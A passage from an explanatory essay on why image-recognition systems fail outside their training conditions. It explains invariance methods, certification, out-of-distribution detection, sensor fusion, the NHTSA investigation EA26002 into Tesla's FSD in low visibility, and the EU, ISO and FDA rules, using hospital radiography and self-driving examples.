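The program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this sum, then raises γ if the loss on the copies is above ε or lowers it if the loss is below. Training ignores the copies when γ = 0, and amounts to using a transformed copy three times out of four when γ = 3. The developer no longer has to choose this proportion, but still has to choose ε and the set of transformations.

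To find difficult transformations, the program starts with a random one and repeatedly proposes another. It always accepts a proposal with a higher loss, and accepts one with half the current loss half of the time. Over many steps, it visits each transformation in proportion to its loss. The program runs the network but doesn't need derivatives, so it works with any transformation that a program can carry out.

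Theory gives a limit on how far the best value of this two-step problem can be from that of the original problem. Hounie and colleagues warn that this limit does not guarantee that the network at the end of training will even approximately satisfy the condition.

### When nobody has a formula for the transformation

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, applied the same idea to differences between hospitals. They assume that a hospital e turns an underlying picture x of the tissue into the image G(x, e), and that the correct label does not depend on the hospital. If a model satisfies

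f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every hospital e

then its risk is the same at all of them. Minimising the worst risk over all hospitals, including unseen ones, then reduces to minimising an ordinary average under this constraint.

Nobody knows G, so they learn it. A translation network splits each training image into its content and a code for its domain, then combines the content with a random code to produce the same tissue in a different style. Training penalises the distance between the classifier's predictions for the two versions, and a multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty. After each batch,

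λ ← max(0, λ + η · (distance − margin))

Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and the margin is 0.05. A distance of 0.25 raises λ by 0.02, while a distance of 0.03 lowers it by 0.002. λ keeps growing until the classifier's predictions agree to within the margin.

Constraining the distance between predictions can supplement augmentation. In the earlier scanner-mark example, even after randomising the mark in a fifth of the copies, the predicted probability of illness still varied from 59% to 98% depending on the mark. Augmentation does not remove that difference because it minimises the average loss. The constraint would reduce it.

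Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on benchmarks that include tissue slides from several hospitals and Coloured MNIST. Coloured MNIST violates their theory's assumptions because the colour depends on the label, so the theory does not account for the results on it. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) explains that deliberate label errors in Coloured MNIST limit any model that classifies by shape to 75% accuracy. That paper's method reached 68.5% in the unseen domain.

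Neither kind of constraint guarantees invariance for all inputs. Both limit an average, so a network can satisfy a limit of 0.01 and still change its answer completely on one image in a hundred. The program also checks only the images and transformations it samples. The classifier described earlier errs in a band half a degree wide within a 60-degree range, and a test of one image at 100 random angles would miss that band 43% of the time.

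A learned G adds another problem, because the constraint applies only to changes that G can produce. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their translation networks cannot be expected to capture all the variation in unseen domains. If G was trained without inverted-greyscale images, the classifier may satisfy the constraint perfectly and still fail on those images in the emergency department.

### Adding invariance to a finished network

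Many hospitals will start from a large network that somebody else has trained. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, left such a network F unchanged and added a small adapter E after it. With one transformed copy gx per image, the adapter minimises the average of

½ ‖E(F(x)) − F(x)‖² + ½ ‖E(F(gx)) − F(x)‖²

The first term keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged, so classifiers built on them still work. The second makes the features of a transformed image match those of the original. Both terms compare the adapter's output with F(x), which the adapter cannot change. If the loss only compared E(F(gx)) with E(F(x)), the adapter could become trivially invariant by mapping all images to a single point.

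The classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs from STL10, a dataset with ten classes, and tested on photographs rotated by arbitrary angles. DINO and SwAV are networks trained without labels, while the ResNet-50 was trained with ImageNet's labels.

| Frozen network | Accuracy without adapter | Accuracy with adapter | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 71.2% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| SwAV | 50.4% | 81.6% | 0.1% |
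| ResNet-50 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 13.1% |

With DINO, accuracy on unrotated photographs stayed at about 98%. An adapter for random noise raised accuracy on noisy photographs from 58% to 86%.

The collision rate helps to explain the differences. It is the share of turned images whose features lie closest to those of an ordinary image from a different class, after the best overall shift and rotation has aligned the two sets of features. If the features of a turned cat lie among those of dogs, the adapter cannot move them back without disturbing the dogs' features too. On the ResNet-50, the loss above failed altogether, and accuracy fell to about 50% even on unturned photographs. The 70.1% comes from a second loss that does not tie each feature to its old position.

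As with augmentation, the developer of an adapter has to know the transformation and be able to apply it, and the resulting invariance is only approximate. Eikenberry and colleagues point out that an adapter trained separately on rotations and shifts will generally not be invariant to the two combined. The developer has to train on the combination to get that invariance, and training takes longer as the number of ways to vary the image grows.

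### Proving it for one image

Certification tries to prove that a trained model's answer for a single image stays the same over a whole range of changes. Suppose the margin between the scores of the top class and the runner-up provably changes by at most 4 per degree of rotation. If a tester checks the image every 0.1 degrees, every angle in the range is within 0.05 degrees of a check, so the margin can fall by at most 0.2 between checks. A margin above 0.2 at all 601 angles from −30 to 30 degrees therefore proves that the answer is constant over the whole range.

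The difficult part is proving a limit such as 4 per degree. One way is to replace each pixel by the range of values it can take and carry the ranges through the network, layer by layer. Take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and let the brightness of the whole image change by up to 0.1 in either direction. A unit that computes twice the first pixel minus the second gets

2 × [0.4, 0.6] − [0.2, 0.4] = [0.4, 1.0]

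The true range is 0.6 to 0.8, because both pixels brighten together and the change largely cancels. The calculated range is three times as wide as the true one. If each of ten layers tripled the width, the final range would be about 59,000 times as wide as the true one, and the proof would fail even for a perfectly stable network. Better methods track how the pixels change together, or divide the brightness range into small pieces and verify the network on each one separately. Both approaches take more computation.

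*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) has a chapter on certification against real-world shifts. The method encloses each unit's curved response between straight lines, which it refines step by step. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller than radiographs.

Randomised smoothing avoids following the layers altogether. It replaces the network by a vote: change the brightness of the image by many random amounts from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, run the network on each version, and give the commonest answer. Suppose a share p of all such changes, more than half, leads to the answer "pneumonia". If somebody now brightens the image by δ, the bell curve moves by δ. In the worst case, "pneumonia" wins only for brightness changes below some threshold t, where

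t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The share that still votes for pneumonia is then Φ((t − δ)/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than t. The answer of the vote is therefore constant for all changes in brightness smaller than t.

If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and σ = 0.1, a share of 80% certifies changes of up to 0.08. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 random versions, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.7%, which certifies changes of up to 0.27. Certifying one image this way takes 1,000 runs of the network, and the result applies only to the vote, not to the network itself.

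The proof assumes that brightening an image by one amount and then by another equals brightening it once by the sum. This fails when pixels reach maximum brightness. Rotation has a similar problem because it requires interpolating between pixels, so a certificate for rotation also has to bound the interpolation error.

Researchers summarise the performance of such methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably classifies the same way over the stated range. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 radiographs correctly and the proof succeeds for 620 of those, its certified accuracy is 62%. Its predictions on some of the other 280 may be just as stable, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The figure applies only to these 1,000 radiographs, so a new patient's radiograph needs its own proof. That proof can be run at the time of use because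 it needs no label, but the prediction it proves stable may be wrong.

### Invariance without a transformation

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require anybody to name a transformation. The developer only has to record which hospital each image came from. The method looks for features Φ(x) whose relation to the label is the same at every training hospital:

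P(y | Φ(x)) is the same in every domain

Suppose predictions based on visible anatomy are correct for 90% of patients at every hospital. The anatomy passes the invariance test because its accuracy is the same everywhere. If predictions based on a scanner mark are correct for 97% of patients at hospital A and 93% at hospital B, the method discards the mark because its accuracy varies, even though it is the better predictor at both hospitals.

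A second shortcut can defeat the test. Suppose the framing of the chest is right for 93% of patients at A and 97% at B, the reverse of the mark's rates. Suppose also that half of the patients at each hospital are ill and that all the cues err independently given the diagnosis. A feature could then be the number of these two shortcuts that point to illness. Among ill patients, the probability that both do is 0.97 × 0.93, or 90.2%, at each hospital. The probabilities of the other counts also match across hospitals, so the feature passes the test even though it uses only shortcuts.

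The best classifier that passes uses the two shortcuts when they agree and the anatomy when they disagree. It misclassifies 1.2% of patients at hospitals A and B, compared with 10% for a classifier that uses only the anatomy. At a new hospital where neither shortcut is related to illness, it misclassifies 30%.

Data from a third hospital with a different pattern would reveal this. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that the problem is general. Even in a linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more training domains than shortcut features. Nobody knows how many shortcuts a set of radiographs contains, so a developer cannot tell how many hospitals are needed. They also showed that, for non-linear models, the method can fail badly when the test data differ too much from the training data, even though it was designed to handle such differences.

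Its practical record is also weak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks for comparing such methods on equal terms. Robey and colleagues cite a large comparison in which no existing method did significantly better than carefully implemented ordinary risk minimisation. They add that methods based on the condition above did not significantly improve on it either. These findings date from 2020 and 2021 and do not rule out better methods, but they show that a principle that seems sound can add little to ordinary training.

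### Which differences can somebody write down?

Some differences between hospitals do have a formula. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, inverting the greyscale replaces x by 1 − x, and inverting twice restores the original. Inversion and "no change" therefore form a group of two, and the model

F(x) = ½ [f(x) + f(1 − x)]

gives the same answer for any radiograph and its inverted copy. Mount Sinai could have had this guarantee without a single image from its emergency department, at the price of running the network twice. Adding the eight combinations of quarter-turns and mirroring would take 16 runs, since every orientation has to appear in both greyscales.

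Methods can firmly guarantee invariance to transformations that somebody can write down, but those make up only a small part of the difference between two hospitals or two streets. The emergency department also used another make of scanner and saw different patients, and nobody has a formula that turns a ward radiograph into the one that the other scanner would have taken. Robey and colleagues consider it challenging to write an equation even for the differences in colour and contrast between hospitals' slides. A program can mirror or darken a street scene exactly, but it is no easier to write a formula for snow that hides the lane markings or a construction site that changes where the car is supposed to go.

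## What can make a system safe outside the conditions its data cover?

When a condition has neither training data nor a formula, a developer can still limit the harm. Most available measures either keep the system away from unfamiliar conditions or ensure that something else detects its failures there.

### Limiting where the system works

A system with a narrower operating domain needs less evidence. The seven factors used earlier to describe a scan gave 48,000 combinations. Suppose a hospital uses its model only on one vendor's scanners, with two protocols, for patients in three of the five age bands who have no implant or second illness. It also rejects scans with more than mild artefacts, which leaves two of the four artefact levels. With these limits, there are 96 combinations, and collecting 30 cases of each would take 3.6 years instead of 1,800. Doctors would read all other scans as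 before, so patients with implants, for example, would not benefit from the model.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this approach with IDx-DR, the first system it allowed to screen for an eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes and one model of camera. In the trial that supported the authorisation, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose photographs experts could grade.

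Somebody has to check that the conditions hold. A patient's age or the model of a camera is easy to check, because both are on record. Fog is harder, because a car without other sensors has to detect it with the same cameras that the fog impairs. Fog can also appear during a journey, when it is too late to keep the car from setting off.

A system can also fail inside its operating domain. School buses are common on city streets, but *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (News, 2026) reports that US regulators found numerous cases of Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses that had flashing red lights or extended stop arms.

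### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A system could also detect unfamiliar images and reject them instead of classifying them. The simplest detector rejects an image when the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold such as 90%. Others measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

A developer can choose the threshold by running the detector on familiar images and picking the value at which it refuses, say, 5% of them. This false-alarm rate is an average over P, so more images from P make the estimate more precise. But estimating the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts, requires a sample of unfamiliar images, and a sample of foggy scenes gives the miss rate only for fog.

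Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. (Their "unfamiliar" images belong to new classes, the narrower sense of OOD.) The learner trains only on familiar images. In use, an unknown share α of the images is unfamiliar, and the risk is

R_α = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is the risk on familiar images and R_out the risk on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if, with enough familiar images, the learner's risk approaches the lowest that any detector in its class can reach, whatever the unfamiliar images turn out to be.

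This is impossible under fairly general conditions when familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones are so dark and blurred that they look alike. Accepting these images adds 0.4α to the risk, where α is the weight of unfamiliar images in the risk, and refusing them adds 0.1(1 − α). Refusing is better only if α is above 20%. The learner doesn't know α or the 40% figure, and can't learn either from additional familiar images.

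Zhen Fang and colleagues also proved that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm succeeds if the unfamiliar images may come from any distribution. Some detectors of limited complexity fail even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. One of the paper's positive results is that a large enough network can learn detection if there are finitely many possible images and none is both familiar and unfamiliar. One way to do this is to wait until every familiar image has appeared and refuse all others. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white pictures of just 10 × 10 pixels, so this result is of little practical help. The more useful positive results assume something about the distributions, as the guarantees for generalisation do.

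A 2025 paper by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticises the detectors now in use. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has a feature that indicates a dog, the classifier can label it a dog with high confidence. An ordinary photograph of a cat that looks rather like a dog gets low confidence, although nothing about it is unfamiliar. Detectors that measure distance between features have a similar weakness, because the features are not trained to represent everything in the image. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove the mismatch between what these detectors measure and whether an image is unfamiliar.

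Detectors are still useful, because many unfamiliar images do get low confidence, and catching half of them is better than catching none. But a detector can also respond to differences that don't affect the model's accuracy. Compton and colleagues could distinguish hospitals by traces in a few pixels of an X-ray. A detector that picked up those traces might reject every image from a new hospital, including those the model would read correctly.

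False alarms also limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these while rejecting 5% of familiar images. Out of 100,000 images, it rejects 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and people who deal with them every day may start to ignore them.

### What happens after a refusal

When a system in a hospital rejects an image, a doctor can usually review it instead, though this takes time. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of 1,838 images for low quality. Nurses often took the photographs in poorly lit rooms. The system worked as intended, but a rejection could make a patient travel to a specialist unnecessarily.

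A car has much less time. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) towards a stationary vehicle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 metres. The warning therefore has to come at least 109 metres before the obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 60 metres, a warning triggered by seeing the obstacle comes too late, so the system has to warn about the fog itself. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has not been steering.

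The driver may not be ready to take over. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate if the light is poor, something covers the camera, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The monitoring is therefore itself a vision system with a limited operating domain. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with driver assistance engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

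Stopping the car isn't always safe either, because a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal crashes in the US in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether the cars had stopped as a precaution.

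### A second kind of sensor

A camera needs visible light from the scene. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, and lidar does the same with laser light. Radio waves are much longer than light waves and pass through fog and dust with little loss, so a system with radar may detect a car that is invisible in the camera image, even if its training data include no images of fog.

How much adding a second sensor helps depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and a radar misses 2%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.02% of obstacles. If the radar misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, the figure is 0.5%, which is 25 times as high. A tester who measures each sensor separately cannot tell these cases apart.

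The system also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, giving a similar reason for switching off radar. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial networks should be enough. The article responds that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is fair for radar but overstated for lidar, because fog scatters laser light too.

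For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera, and still found extreme weather too rare to train on. So they trained a network on clear weather only. It weighted each sensor by an estimate of how much information that sensor was providing at each point. In fog and snow it detected objects better than earlier ways of combining sensors. This is good evidence that a suitable design can partly replace training data from bad weather, although the designers had to know that bad weather reduces the information in a sensor's signal.

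Waymo's cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. Their low crash rate is consistent with the case for using several kinds of sensor, but Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, its software and where its cars drive, so the sensors' contribution can't be determined from the crash rate. Yeniçağ also reports that Musk said the biggest obstacle to driving at night is detecting low-contrast animals in dim light, such as a small dark cat on grey asphalt.

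### Glare, fog and dust: investigation EA26002

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes by itself, but the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras with radar to cameras alone. It added a degradation detector, a program that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This detector is a fallback of the kind described above and is in millions of cars.

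NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened a preliminary investigation covering an estimated 2,410,002 Tesla vehicles on 17 October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

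On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that typically comes before a potential recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. The agency has yet to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

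NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the detector either missed the impairment or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

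Tesla began working on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, according to Tesla's analysis. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA also notes that Tesla claimed in April 2025 to have a new way of processing the camera signal that eliminates the degradation from glare.

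The agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, which leaves out ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights deal with those. Several of the requests bear directly on how such a fallback can fail:

- For two versions of the detector, how many training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and how many correct detections, misses and false alarms did each version produce?
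- Which conditions can the system not recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its detection and the warning?
- Why did Tesla change the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?
- What did Tesla change to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and did this make the detector miss more?

NHTSA also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asks whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions. In another, Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet drives about 206 million miles a day and must meet many rare events, but a car can meet one without anyone recording or labelling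 it, or the system learning the right response.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the radar document and reducing false alarms. Answers to the questions about the detector's training data were still due on the original date. By mid-November 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or of the investigation closing.

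EA26002 is an investigation, so NHTSA has not established that the cars have a defect. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. NHTSA has asked for FSD's mileage by month and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

The case also concerns sensing and warnings, so it does not by itself show a limit of training data. If glare saturates the camera sensor, the image may contain no trace of the car ahead, and no number of training images would let the system detect the car from that image. The detector might still have been able to recognise the glare. If Tesla's figures show that it trained on very few examples of glare, poor coverage becomes a plausible explanation. If it trained on many, the cause is more likely to be the cameras, the threshold or the timing of the warning.

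### Testing at each new site

Before relying on a model, a hospital can run it silently on its own patients and compare its results with the doctors' diagnoses. This measures the risk under Q′ directly. A similar test would have revealed the problem with the wildlife-camera model that failed on other datasets from its own region.

Testing requires more data when a disease is rare. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of sick patients, a tester needs the same 299 error-free cases as before, but all of them must come from sick patients. In Zech and colleagues' data, 1.0% of Indiana's radiographs were labeled "pneumonia", so finding 299 such cases would take about 30,000 radiographs. Indiana supplied 3,807, which contain about 38 cases. Even if the model caught all 38, the tester could rule out only miss rates above 7.6%.

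Hospitals can pool their results, but then they have to assume again that the hospitals are alike. A hospital can also test a model in stages, starting by letting it put urgent cases first while doctors still read every image. The doctors' readings provide labelled cases from the hospital's own patients, and a miss by the model does less harm because a doctor will still see the image.

### Watching the system in use

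A successful test covers only the scanners and patients in use when it was run. A hospital can detect later changes by monitoring the images, the model's outputs or its errors.

Monitoring the images is fast because it needs no labels. A program that tracked average brightness would probably have detected the inverted greyscale in Mount Sinai's emergency department on the first day. But this kind of monitoring doesn't show whether a change affects the diagnosis, and it misses cases where the images stay the same but the meaning of a scanner mark changes.

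Monitoring errors is more informative but slow. Suppose a scanner update doubles a model's error rate from 1% to 2%. The hospital takes 100 images a day and later learns the true diagnosis for ten of them. After 100 days, it will have found about 20 errors instead of 10, enough to be fairly sure that the error rate has changed. By then the model has read 10,000 images and made about 100 extra errors.

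Someone also has to recognise the failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Driving hundreds of millions of miles a day is of limited use for monitoring if the records can't show which crashes happened in fog.

The process sometimes works. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes how Tesla's updates improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and aimed to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation. NHTSA closed its investigation because of these updates and because the incidents had been rare and minor.

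Waymo's fix for the school bus problem worked less well. Waymo finished updating the affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. But most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after the update, and on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. A News does not report why the violations continued. The sequence shows that an update needs its own test before anyone counts the problem as solved. An update can also spread a new mistake to every car in a fleet within days.

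### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, the ISO 21448 standard for road vehicles and the FDA's guidance on medical devices show how far these measures have become obligations.

| Rules | Coverage | Evidence of performance | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Required, for the intended purpose | Required | Optional, as a means to robustness |
| ISO 21448 | A search for hazardous scenarios | Required | One of several ways to reduce risk |
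| FDA guidance | Test data should represent the intended patients | The main demand | No general demand for one |

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, and developers must identify any gaps in them. These rules require coverage, but representative data can still miss rare conditions. If a scanner fault affects one image in 100,000, a representative sample of 50,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none.

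Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust throughout its life, and requires the developer to state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or requires a proof of invariance.

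The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which under the original Act included most medical AI. Cars mostly remain under separate vehicle-approval law, so Articles 10 and 15 do not bind their makers directly.

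ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera faces the sun. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, for example by adding another sensor or narrowing the operating domain. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied test drives and simulations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves developers to justify what counts as acceptable.

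A classical estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is N₁/N, where N is the number of independently recorded incidents and N₁ is the number whose kind has occurred exactly once. With 300 such incidents among 10,000, the chance is about 3%. The estimate applies only to the roads where the incidents happened, not to a city with different weather, and it doesn't distinguish harmless new incidents from deadly ones. For this reason, ISO 21448 also calls for developers to keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on sale.

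In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI in medical devices, the FDA recommends that developers test on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and that they report results for subgroups as well as the average. It also encourages plans for monitoring how devices perform once they are on the market. Such guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it may find it harder to get a device authorised.

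Under final FDA guidance from December 2024, a developer can ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for updates together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each one must pass and the risks involved. For example, a plan might let the developer retrain the device for a new make of scanner and release the update without a new application, but only if sensitivity on a fixed set of that scanner's images stays above 90%. The plan cannot cover a scanner fault that nobody foresaw, and blocking a bad update does not help patients if the version already in use is failing on the new scanner.
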